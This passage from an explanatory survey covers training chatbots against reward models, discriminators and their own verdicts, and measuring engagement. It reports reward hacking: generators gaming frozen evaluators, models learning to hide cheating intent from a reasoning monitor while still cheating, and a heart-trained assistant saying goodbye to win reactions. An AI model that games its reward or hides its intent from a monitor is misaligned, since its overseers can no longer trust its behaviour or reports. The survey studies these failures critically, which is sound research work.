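| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model left the generator much worse than no training. The same happened with a Qwen model, whose accuracy on simple word problems fell from 74.1 to 30.8 per cent with the frozen reward model but rose to 77.0 per cent with the updated one. The gaming became visible around step 120 of training, when the Qwen model's rewards from the frozen reward model jumped to nearly the maximum of 1 while its accuracy on another test fell from 58 per cent to below 52. With the updated reward model, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

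The updates clearly rescued the reward model, but it was then only half a point better than the checking program alone. Its negative examples are altered copies of correct answers, not the answers that earned the generator undeserved rewards, so the updates don't correct each trick directly. They may work because an answer and its altered copy differ mainly in the result, which forces the reward model to score the result rather than the style.

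*Cooper* lists its dependence on checkable answers, which chit-chat lacks, among its limitations.

### Fresh choices from people

The slower way to keep an evaluator up to date is to have people compare the generator's newest replies and retrain the evaluator on their choices, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Unlike a discriminator's labels, these choices record which of two machine-written replies people prefer, and they allow a machine-written reply to beat a human one.

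The drawback of getting verdicts on new replies during training is the amount of work. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, 200,000 prompts with eight replies each, over two passes, gave the discriminator 3.2 million comparisons during adversarial training, more than 50 times as many as Ziegler and colleagues' largest set of human choices. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that adversarial training can reuse the same reference replies throughout, whereas getting a verdict on each new reply adds work every time, even when the verdicts come from a language model.

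People would not need to label replies at every step. Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator lasted about 300 steps before the generator began to game it. If each retrained evaluator lasted as long, a run of 1,600 steps would need about five rounds of new labels. This is a rough estimate, because an evaluator trained on human choices may have weaknesses that are easier or harder to find than the discriminator's.

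Recent evidence suggests that new labels help under some conditions. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites a study by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly refreshing the reward model reduced overoptimisation, but only with certain methods of updating it and carrying over older data. Older data probably matter because each new batch may be too small for an evaluator to learn much from alone. But if old comparisons greatly outnumber new ones, the evaluator will still learn mostly about replies that the generator no longer writes.

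Some systems save money by having a language model label the new replies. This keeps the evaluator up to date with the generator, but the evaluator also learns the labelling model's systematic errors. If that model rates flattering replies too highly, fresh labels will keep training the evaluator to do the same.

### When the generator adapts to each repair

Wang and colleagues recommend updating the evaluator as the generator's responses drift from the evaluator's training data, but they warn that the two networks can learn the same shortcut. For example, if both treat exclamation marks as a sign of warmth and also produce the new training labels, nothing in the data contradicts this. They conclude that the process needs either preferences from outside the two networks or an evaluator trained specifically to find the generator's faults.

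Repairing the evaluator can also train the generator to hide a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the written reasoning of models solving coding tasks and was good at spotting attempts to cheat. When the researchers made the monitor's verdicts part of the reward, models learned to leave the intention to cheat out of their reasoning and went on cheating. In chit-chat, a generator that loses reward for obvious flattery might similarly switch to subtler flattery that the evaluator misses.

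### Oscillation, lost variety and drift

The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. Chi and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 with the full method. When the discriminator skipped the first pass of training, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation alone. When the generator skipped it, the score was 49.7, apparently because its replies were so easy to recognise that the discriminator's scores gave it little guidance. Replacing a three-billion-parameter discriminator with a stronger seven-billion one also lowered the smallest Qwen model's score, from 48.9 to 47.8. Larger evaluators were harder to game in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, but those evaluators stayed fixed while the generator trained.

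Even well-matched networks can go round in circles. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trace this to the discriminator's habit of learning only from the latest replies. They prove that under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best possible score for a reply is

$$s(c, y) = \log \frac{p_T(y \mid c)}{p_G(y \mid c)} + \text{constant}$$

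where $p_T$ is the probability that the reference source (a person or a stronger model) gives the reply and $p_G$ the probability that the generator gives it. A bad reply's score therefore rises as soon as the generator stops writing it.

Suppose people answer the dog message with a curious question 60 per cent of the time, a flat reply 20 per cent and a gushing reply 20 per cent. The generator starts with 80 per cent flat replies and 10 per cent of each of the others. After some training it has swung to 80 per cent gushing replies, with 10 per cent of each of the others. With the constant set to zero, the ideal scores are:

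| Reply | Before the swing | After it, latest replies only | After it, half old and half new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −1.39 | 0.69 | −0.81 |
| Gushing | 0.69 | −1.39 | −0.81 |
| Curious | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

If the discriminator learns only from the latest replies, the flat reply now scores well above the generator's average of −0.86, so training makes it more common again. If half of the generator's replies in the discriminator's training data come from before the swing, the average is −0.55 and the flat reply scores below it, so training makes only the curious question more common.

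Ma and colleagues tried this remedy on the same task as Chi and colleagues, with a store of 4,096 recent comparisons that supplied half of each discriminator batch. The generator still learned only from its newest replies. Three language models judged the results for two generators on four sets of prompts. The version with the store scored higher in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the generator and the judge. Over a run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50 per cent six times without the store and once with it. Below 50 per cent, the discriminator scores the generator's replies above the reference replies more often than not.

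The results are consistent, but the 24 comparisons share prompts and judges, and no people rated the replies. The accuracy figures also depend on how the generator changed, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The store covers only about 16 steps of training, so the discriminator could not train on stored examples of a fault that disappeared 100 steps earlier.

Adversarial training can also reduce variety. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues had a simple model imitate a source that picked digits from 0 to 9 and favoured several separate groups of them. The model could represent only one group well. It spread its choices over all the digits when trained by imitation, but adversarial training made it concentrate on the digits it could imitate well. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage for a small model that can't reproduce everything its teacher does. In chit-chat, though, it could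 lead a chatbot to ask every pet owner the same question. JGR's generator, which is also trained alternately with its ranker, lost variety too.

In principle, a discriminator discourages repetition, because it can learn to treat a reply that the generator overuses as a sign of machine writing. But it can learn this only after the overuse has begun, and the generator may then switch to another stock reply, cycling through such replies without becoming more varied. Kannan and Vinyals suggested showing the discriminator several generated replies together, which would expose repetition immediately.

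An evaluator may also drift away from human judgement while training appears stable. Adversarial training assumes that the reference reply is always better than the generator's. That was safe for a chatbot in 2017, but raters found Diamante's replies more engaging than its annotators'. If Diamante's evaluator kept training on new labels that always ranked the annotators' replies higher, many of those labels would be wrong, and it would learn to give low scores to replies that people like.

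A team can check for drift by testing the evaluator on the same labelled examples throughout training. On such a test, *Cooper*'s reward model stayed at about 89.7 per cent accuracy, varying by less than half a point. For chit-chat, the examples would be human choices between replies, kept out of training. These replies would all be older ones, so an evaluator could pass the test and still misjudge a style the generator had just picked up. To catch that, people would have to compare some of the generator's current replies.

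## Can a model be trained on its own verdicts?

Diamante scores 20 candidate replies and returns the best one, but the scores never change how it writes. A team could also train the model on its own judgements, so that it writes more like its top-scoring replies and less like its lowest-scoring ones. Experiments with general-purpose assistants suggest that this works for a few rounds, as long as the model first learned to judge from human choices. After that the gains tend to shrink, and the model's judgements can drift in ways that nothing inside the loop corrects.

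### Teaching both skills before the loop begins

In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 43,835 preference pairs from conversations between people and an AI assistant. They used each pair to train Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, both to write the preferred reply and to judge which reply was better. To judge, the model reads the two replies, labelled A and B, and answers with the letter of the better one. Because it answers in text, as it does for any other request, it needs no extra output layer.

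Lee and colleagues made two copies of the trained model. One copy, the generator, writes two replies to each message. The other copy, whose weights stay fixed, picks the better one. It reads the replies in both orders, because language models often favour a reply for its position. The generator then learns from the verdict through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid c)}{\rho(y_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid c)}{\rho(y_l\mid c)}\right)$$

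Here π is the generator and ρ is the fixed copy. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, but it scores each reply by how much more probable the reply has become since training began. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the generator doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1.

GPT-4 compared the resulting models with an older OpenAI model on 805 general requests:

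| Training | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred replies | None | 24.8% |
| DPO on the human pairs | None | 35.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Separate reward model | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Model trained on both skills | 28.5% |
| DPO on fresh replies | Fixed copy of the generator | 44.9% |
| DPO on fresh replies | The generator itself, as it changes | 42.4% |

Self-judgement gave the best result, but it is not clear that sharing a model was the reason. Under reinforcement learning, the separate reward model did better than the shared one, which Lee and colleagues think is because the probability of a letter is a poor substitute for a score. Using fresh replies seems to matter more than sharing a model. Starting from the model trained on both skills, DPO reached 28.6 per cent with the original human pairs, 32.0 per cent with replies written before training,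 and 44.9 per cent with replies written during it. The table does not include a separate reward model that chooses between the same fresh replies, and such a model might have done just as well.

In the last row, the changing judge did slightly worse than the fixed one, whereas updating the discriminator prevented gaming in Chi and colleagues' experiment. The labels probably explain the difference. Chi and colleagues' discriminator kept learning from new examples labeled with their known source. Lee and colleagues' generator changes as a judge only because it is learning to write, so there is no particular reason for its verdicts to improve.

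Learning to judge may have made the model somewhat worse at writing. Before any self-training, the model trained to do both had a win rate of 20.3 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for the one trained only to write. But it judged slightly better than the separate reward model: its verdicts matched people's on 67.8 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 66.1 per cent. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap was wider, at 72.1 per cent compared with 66.9 per cent.

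The self-judging model's large lead over ordinary DPO shrank on a second dataset, in which GPT-4 had supplied the preferences. The self-judging model won 80.8 per cent of comparisons and the DPO model won 80.3, although the self-judging model had a clearer lead on a different test. Lee and colleagues also repeated the loop with a version trained to give reasons for its verdicts. Its responses kept improving, by less each round, while the accuracy of its verdicts held steady.

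### Two rounds without new human labels

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used much less human data and a larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They trained it to write on 3,200 human examples and to judge on another 1,630. Each judging example included a brief explanation followed by a mark out of five. People had only ranked the replies, so an earlier version of the model wrote the explanations and marks, and Yuan and colleagues kept those that agreed with the human ranking.

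From then on, the model supplied its own labels. It wrote four replies to each new request and marked each one three times. The replies with the highest and lowest average marks became a preference pair for DPO, and the retrained model repeated the process. Yuan and colleagues speak of three iterations, but the first is the training on human data, so the model went through two rounds of learning from its own verdicts:

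| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of its own verdicts | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model's judging improved without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions in general, including the instruction to judge. But the human data improved its judgement far more than self-training did. A version trained only on the writing examples agreed with the human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. The 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3.0.

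The replies also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may have favoured longer replies. Yuan and colleagues blindly compared 50 replies from each stage with those of a baseline, and their verdicts followed the same trend as GPT-4's. The gain is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact of GPT-4's judging, though people may favour long replies too. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to find out when.

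### Where the improvement levels off

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four rounds and added a third role, the meta-judge. The model marks the same reply 11 times, explaining its verdict in writing each time. As meta-judge, it then compares these verdicts two at a time and decides which follows the marking criteria more accurately. The best and worst verdicts form a preference pair, so the model is trained to judge replies as well as write them.

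The same paper also ran ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point. Both versions had a rule against long replies, and the first test below also corrects for length:

| Round | Self-rewarding, general requests | With meta-judge, general requests | Self-rewarding, hard requests | With meta-judge, hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
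| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Self-rewarding training stopped improving in about the fourth round. The version with a meta-judge was still improving on general requests, but its advantage on hard requests was within the margin of error, about two points.

The meta-judge became unreliable much sooner. When two verdicts had different marks, it chose the higher one 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. The judge learned from these choices, and the average mark it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. When most replies get nearly full marks, it is hard to tell from the marks which is best. The meta-judge also increasingly chose whichever verdict came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, but it continued to mark replies in the last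 two.

The judge needed to improve surprisingly little. On 170 pairs of replies from the original model, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0 per cent of the time before training and 57.4 per cent after four rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But the training loop uses the best and worst of seven replies, each scored 11 times, and these extremes are easier to tell apart than ordinary pairs. When the judge picked the extremes itself, GPT-4 agreed with its order 64.5 per cent of the time after the fourth round. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 64.4 per cent, so better judging on this measure doesn't explain why the version with a meta-judge wrote better replies at that point.

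The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds. The researchers attribute this to the growing difference between the model's replies and the human-written ones in that test.

### Is a model's own verdict better than a separate one?

In its first round, *Meta-Rewarding* compared training on the generator's own verdicts with training on the choices of a separate reward model four times the generator's size. The generator's verdicts gave a win rate of 27.9 per cent, and the separate model's choices gave 24.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the larger model favoured long replies, so a better separate reward model could have reversed the result.

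*URPO* makes the comparison more carefully. Its training batches mix three kinds of task. For maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer. For ordinary requests, the model writes eight replies, scores them all in one go and uses those scores as the reward. The third kind of task shows the model several replies that people or other models have ranked, and rewards it for scoring them in the right order:

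$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of replies, *s* the model's scores and *g* the ranking they should match, with higher values for better replies. Suppose the right order for the dog owner's message is the curious reply, then the gushing one, then the flat one. If the model scores them 8, 9 and 3, it gets two of the three pairs right, and the reward is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A perfect order gives a reward of 1 and a reversed one −1. The model trains on ranking and checkable problems for 100 steps before it starts to score its own replies.

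For comparison, a separate reward model learned from the same rankings, used the same scoring format and then stayed fixed while the generator trained:

| Starting model | General requests, separate | General requests, own scores | Maths, separate | Maths, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

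Training the generator on its own scores gave better results on general requests than training it on a separate model's scores in all three cases, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. In maths, where a program rather than the model judged the answers, the results were mixed. However, the generator that scored itself had also been trained to rank replies, and the other hadn't. That training might have improved its writing even if a separate model had supplied the scores. A third version, with the ranking training and a separate scorer, would show how much of the lead comes from self-judgement.

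Training on its own scores helped the Qwen2.5 model answer general requests. It scored 31.4 on them after training on ranking and checkable problems alone, and 44.8 when it also practised on requests that it judged itself. But without the ranked replies it judged poorly, scoring 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two replies, while the separate reward model scored 83.6. *URPO* compares the separate model's score with an 85.2 that comes from a run with no self-judged requests. That result is evidence that reasoning practice helps a judge, but it can't show whether judging its own replies helps too.

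At least one large developer, DeepSeek, has used a model's own verdicts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gives itself feedback on open-ended questions by taking a vote over several of its own judgments. On RewardBench, voting over six judgments raised its average score from 87.0 to 89.6. That is a good score for a judge, but it does not measure how much the feedback improved the model's replies.

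Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, keep the model's verdicts out of its reward altogether. They train it on maths problems, many with images, and a rule gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The same answers then serve as judging practice. The model has to decide whether an answer is right, choose the better of two, or repair a wrong one. On seven tests of visual maths, a seven-billion-parameter model improved like this:

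| Training | Maths | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

In *SPARK*, training one model to both generate and evaluate responses worked better than training it on either skill alone. Liu and colleagues compare this approach with using a separate reward model only by the computing needed, and they estimate that a separate model requires about twice as much. So *SPARK* is evidence for teaching one model both skills, but it doesn't test whether the model's own verdicts make a good reward.

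### Shared blind spots

A mistake that the generator and the evaluator share, such as overrating gushing replies, affects one reply at a time in reranking, but becomes a training label in a self-judging loop. The next version of the model is then more likely to produce gushing replies.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version of the loop, in which the model's verdict on a reply is just the logarithm of the probability that it would write it. Its training objective then aims for

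$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')} = \log\pi_t(y)-\log\pi_t(y')$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model after round *t*, and *y* and *y′* are two replies to the same message. Moving the old probabilities to one side gives

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}\right)^2$$

Each round squares the odds, so a model that starts out 1,000 times as likely to write "That's nice." as the curious question ends the first round a million times as likely to. This may be useful for maths problems whose most probable answer is usually right. In chit-chat, the most probable replies tend to be dull, so it would make the original problem of dull replies much worse.

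The judges in the experiments above do more than this. They evaluate the reply under a separate prompt, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that a language model can reject an answer it would readily generate. Some disagreement of this kind is useful for self-training, because without it the verdicts would give the generator no new information.

A judge may still give text a higher score for resembling its own writing, which is known as self-preference. In a self-judging loop the same model writes all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its own style cancels out. A bonus for the replies that are most typical of it does not. Suppose the judge's score is

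$$s = q + b\log\pi(y\mid c)$$

where *q* is the reply's real quality and *b* the strength of the bias. Let the curious reply have a quality of 2.0 and a probability of one in 100,000, and the flat reply 0.5 and one in 100. The flat reply then wins whenever *b* is above about 0.22. A fixed bonus would matter in a system like Diamante's, where the training pairs set people's replies against the model's. *Meta-Rewarding* reports a related limit, that its judge improved little at marking replies it had not written itself.

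Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts corrects its occasional mistakes but reinforces those it makes most of the time. If the judge prefers the gushing reply 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent votes will prefer it 84 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, voting raised DeepSeek-V3's RewardBench score for reasoning from 84.3 to 89.2 but left its score for ordinary chat at 96.9.

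A model can also exploit its own judgement without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) uses one language model, under two different prompts, to revise an essay and evaluate the result. The writer receives the evaluator's comments in its context and revises the essay to suit them. People mark the essays by the same criteria, and reward hacking here means that the evaluator's marks drift well away from theirs. With a chatbot, the evaluator might ask for more warmth, the writer might add exclamation marks, and the evaluator might then raise its mark because the reply follows its advice.

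Self-correction can also fail because the judge is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues had their model check and revise its own maths answers before any training, its average score fell from 49.1 to 39.9, and its score on one test fell from 62.1 to 24.1. After they trained it to answer problems using the rule-based reward, the same procedure raised its average from 55.2 to 56.6.

### Anchors, separate contexts and new labels

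*URPO*'s ranked replies and *SPARK*'s correct answers act as anchors, information that stays the same when the model's judgments change. A rule can also be an anchor. *Meta-Rewarding* treats all replies to a message that score above a cut-off as equally good and picks the shortest of them as the winner. If the scores run from 3.0 to 4.8, the cut-off is 4.62 at a typical setting. The loser is the longest of the replies near the bottom of the range. This kept the average reply length close to 2,000 characters through all four rounds, but such a rule works only against a bias that the researchers already know about.

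An anchor also has to cover the right subject. Practice at judging maths answers did raise the scores of *SPARK*'s model on two general tests of judgement, from 47.7 to 62.7 and from 45.8 to 49.3. But knowing whether a geometry answer is correct seems unlikely to teach a model much about whether a dog owner wants sympathy or advice.

Giving the generator and the judge separate contexts takes fewer resources than giving them separate weights. The judge sees only the conversation and the reply, not earlier drafts or its own previous comments, so it can't reward a reply for following its advice. This addresses gaming through the context, but the two roles still share any errors in the weights. Separate weights, like those of PrefMind's two models, may help more.

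New human labels are the only one of these remedies that can reveal an error nobody had thought of, and a small number may be enough. Yuan and colleagues' 1,630 judging examples improved the model's agreement with people by more than 13 points, presumably because a large language model has already learned a good deal about what people like. Collecting a similar number on the model's newest replies after every round or two might therefore be affordable. A simple check would need even fewer. Yuan and colleagues used 450 human judgements in their comparison, enough to notice if the replies had become much worse.

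### How much of this applies to chit-chat

The self-judging results come mostly from requests for help, and *SPARK*'s from maths and image questions. The loop seems to suit requests for help better. After two rounds, Yuan and colleagues' model had gained 0.34 points out of ten on maths, code and reasoning. It had gained 0.55 on subjects that included writing and role-play, although its scores there had started much closer to full marks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise says that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in maths, and has the model judge each step of a solution rather than the whole solution.

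The scoring criteria in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* would have to change for an open-domain chatbot. The model gives a reply its fourth point for addressing the question "directly and comprehensively" in the manner of an AI assistant, and its fifth for expert knowledge. A reply such as "Poor thing. Has she come out to eat yet?" would probably get two or three points, and a 300-word guide to nervous dogs five. A team could instead ask whether the other person would want to go on talking. But the choice of criteria makes a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues tried a different five-point scale with a model that had not been trained to judge, its agreement with human rankings was 26.6 per cent instead of 65.1.

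These loops also judge one reply at a time, but how well a chat goes depends on several turns. *Meta-Rewarding* trained its model only on single-turn requests and tested it on two-turn conversations. By the last round, the score for the first reply had risen from 8.32 to 8.74 out of ten, while the score for the second had fallen by up to 0.1. With ordinary self-rewarding, the second reply's score typically fell by more than 0.2 and the first reply's did not improve.

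## Does a higher preference score mean a better conversation?

A high preference score doesn't guarantee that people will enjoy talking to a chatbot or want to talk to it again. In live tests of commercial chatbots, optimizing for higher scores has usually led to longer conversations, more positive reactions or more return visits, until a version was optimized too heavily. There is much less evidence that this optimization leaves users better off. Some of the reactions that companies train on also become more common when a chatbot flatters people, and studies of users' well-being have had mixed results.

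### Five ways to measure engagingness

Engagingness sounds like a single quantity, but researchers measure it in several ways, and each has a blind spot:

| Method | What people do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Rate one reply to a fixed conversation | Repetition and contradiction over several turns |
| Self-chat | Read a conversation in which the chatbot plays both speakers | How the chatbot copes with a real person |
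| Live chat | Talk to the chatbot, then rate it | What people would do if nobody paid them |
| Pairwise votes | Choose between two replies or two conversations | Whether either of them is any good |
| Retention | Come back on a later day | Why they came back |

"Has she come out to eat yet?" is a good reply to the owner of a frightened dog. A chatbot that ended every turn with a similar question would soon become tiresome, but a test that scores each reply separately would still give every one the top score.

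Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested how much the choice of method matters. Their main chatbot was a BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which has to write at least 20 tokens per reply. They compared it with the same model without the minimum length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version that had learned only from Reddit. They expected the main model to beat all three. Its win rates on overall preference were:

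| How crowdworkers judged | Against no minimum length | Against 90 million parameters | Against Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Chose between two finished chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Chose between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rated one chatbot's replies turn by turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rated one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

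In the last two rows each worker saw only one chatbot, so Smith and colleagues estimated the win rates by comparing randomly drawn ratings.

The Reddit-only chatbot often makes little sense in context. People notice this at once when they are in the middle of a conversation, which probably explains the 93 per cent, but they may miss it when reading two finished conversations. Differences in length were much easier to detect when workers saw both chatbots side by side. The small model did about as well as the large one under most methods, so a team that used only the first method would have concluded that 30 times as many parameters made no difference.

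Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate for the main model as a sign that the method is more sensitive. That seems fair for the comparison with the Reddit-only chatbot. In the length comparison, though, workers may favour longer replies, and a method that makes length more visible could then be more biased rather than more sensitive.

The score also depends on how wins are counted. The 93 per cent is the share of conversations in which the main model won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. Averaging over all turns gives 80 per cent. A chatbot that won three out of five turns in every conversation would score 100 per cent when counted by conversation but 60 per cent when averaged over turns.

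Ratings given at the end of a conversation depended more on how workers had rated the later replies than the earlier ones, so good later replies may make up for a dull start. These final ratings were also the least repeatable of the measures, and ratings of single chatbots varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to test all four chatbots at the same time. Diamante's self-chat scores came from a similar kind of rating and may have the same problems, although its pairwise votes support the same conclusion.

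All these workers were chatting as part of a job, in which they played an assigned character, opened with "Hi!" and stopped after six turns each. Smith and colleagues point out that people who want to talk to a chatbot give more natural evidence, with the time they spend and their return visits serving as proxies for how engaging it is. But what these users want may differ from what the researchers are studying, and other groups would find it hard to repeat an experiment that needs a popular app.

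### Rewards from the public

Companies with popular apps can go further and train on those users' reactions. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an app from Chai Research on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's general assistant on heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* covers the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all owned by Meta. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. None of the four reports training a generator and an evaluator jointly in one network, as Diamante does:

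| System | Evaluator | Did it change? | Use of its scores | What the live test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Separate, mostly 124 million parameters | Fixed during each test | Picks the best of four replies | Conversation length, return visits over 30 days |
| Han and colleagues | Separate, 8 billion parameters | No updates reported | Reinforcement learning | Heart reactions |
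| *CharacterFlywheel* | Separate, 70 billion parameters | Retrained as new data arrived | Selects training replies, reinforcement learning | Users' activity over seven days |
| OpenAI | Several reward signals, networks not specified | Not stated | Reinforcement learning | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices, usage |

Irvine and colleagues labelled replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on talking. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They gave new users the same chatbot with one of these evaluators, with an evaluator trained on both signals, or with none, and followed them for 30 days. Compared with the chatbot that had no evaluator, the changes were:

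| What the evaluator predicts | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user goes on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. The evaluator that lengthened conversations the most did the least to increase return visits, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Perhaps some people keep talking because they haven't yet got the reply they wanted.

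Conversation length also depends on things other than what the replies say. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3 per cent shorter. Star ratings were little help as a training signal, because 84 per cent of them were the maximum four stars. Avoiding bad replies seems to matter more than finding outstanding ones. An evaluator trained to predict four-star replies made no measurable difference to conversation length, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10 per cent.

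### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, but only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Han and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on a million examples to predict hearts, then tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to get hearts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions, so it was excellent for comparing chatbot versions like these.

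The next step was to train on its scores, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million messages from users:

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
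| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise, from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies, is real. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 19 per cent. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, the uses closest to open-domain dialogue.

The goodbyes are a case of gaming the evaluator. People tend to give a heart when a conversation has ended pleasantly, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The generator learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training with an evaluator like this would lead a chatbot to wish the dog's owner a wonderful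 weekend instead of asking "Has she come out to eat yet?" Chai's first evaluator would give a high score to almost any reply that kept the owner typing.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. When a new user's heart ratio on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But ten points is a huge change for a reaction that only one reply in 1,000 receives. If the ratio counts hearts per reply, the 28 per cent rise amounts to 0.028 percentage points. If the same relationship held, that would raise the odds of a return visit by about 0.02 per cent, even if hearts caused people to return. The live test didn't measure return visits, so retention may have stayed the same or fallen despite the gain in hearts.

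### Fifteen versions and one failure

*CharacterFlywheel* relies mainly on trained annotators, who choose the more engaging of two replies. Each round, Meta collects new conversations and choices, retrains the evaluators, trains the generator on their scores, and releases the result to some of its users. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch raised engagement compared with the previous version.

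The tests use two measures. Breadth is the share of the test's time periods in which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among active users, so it can rise simply because less active users leave. Suppose 50 people send two messages a week and 50 people send 20. Depth is then 11. If half of the light users leave, depth rises to 14, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to report both. The version with the largest gain in breadth raised it by 8.8 per cent and depth by 11.2 per cent.

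Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, and letting the chatbot add them unasked helped to raise it by another 2.1 per cent.

When Meta released version 12, the failure, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed. On conversations from the public, the evaluator had preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. Version 12 was overoptimised for the evaluator, and the unusually high win rate on public conversations was a warning sign. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats 65 per cent as the ceiling. This limit is a rough guide because it is based on one failure, but the next three versions stayed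 within it and engagement rose again.

Emojis may have been part of the problem. Their use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Meta reduced it afterwards. But version 11 had raised depth by 18.2 per cent, so either users tired of the emojis or the problem had another cause.

In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the evaluator's input. The generator still increased its emoji use from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Fixing some faults that look like gaming therefore requires changing the training conversations rather than the evaluator.

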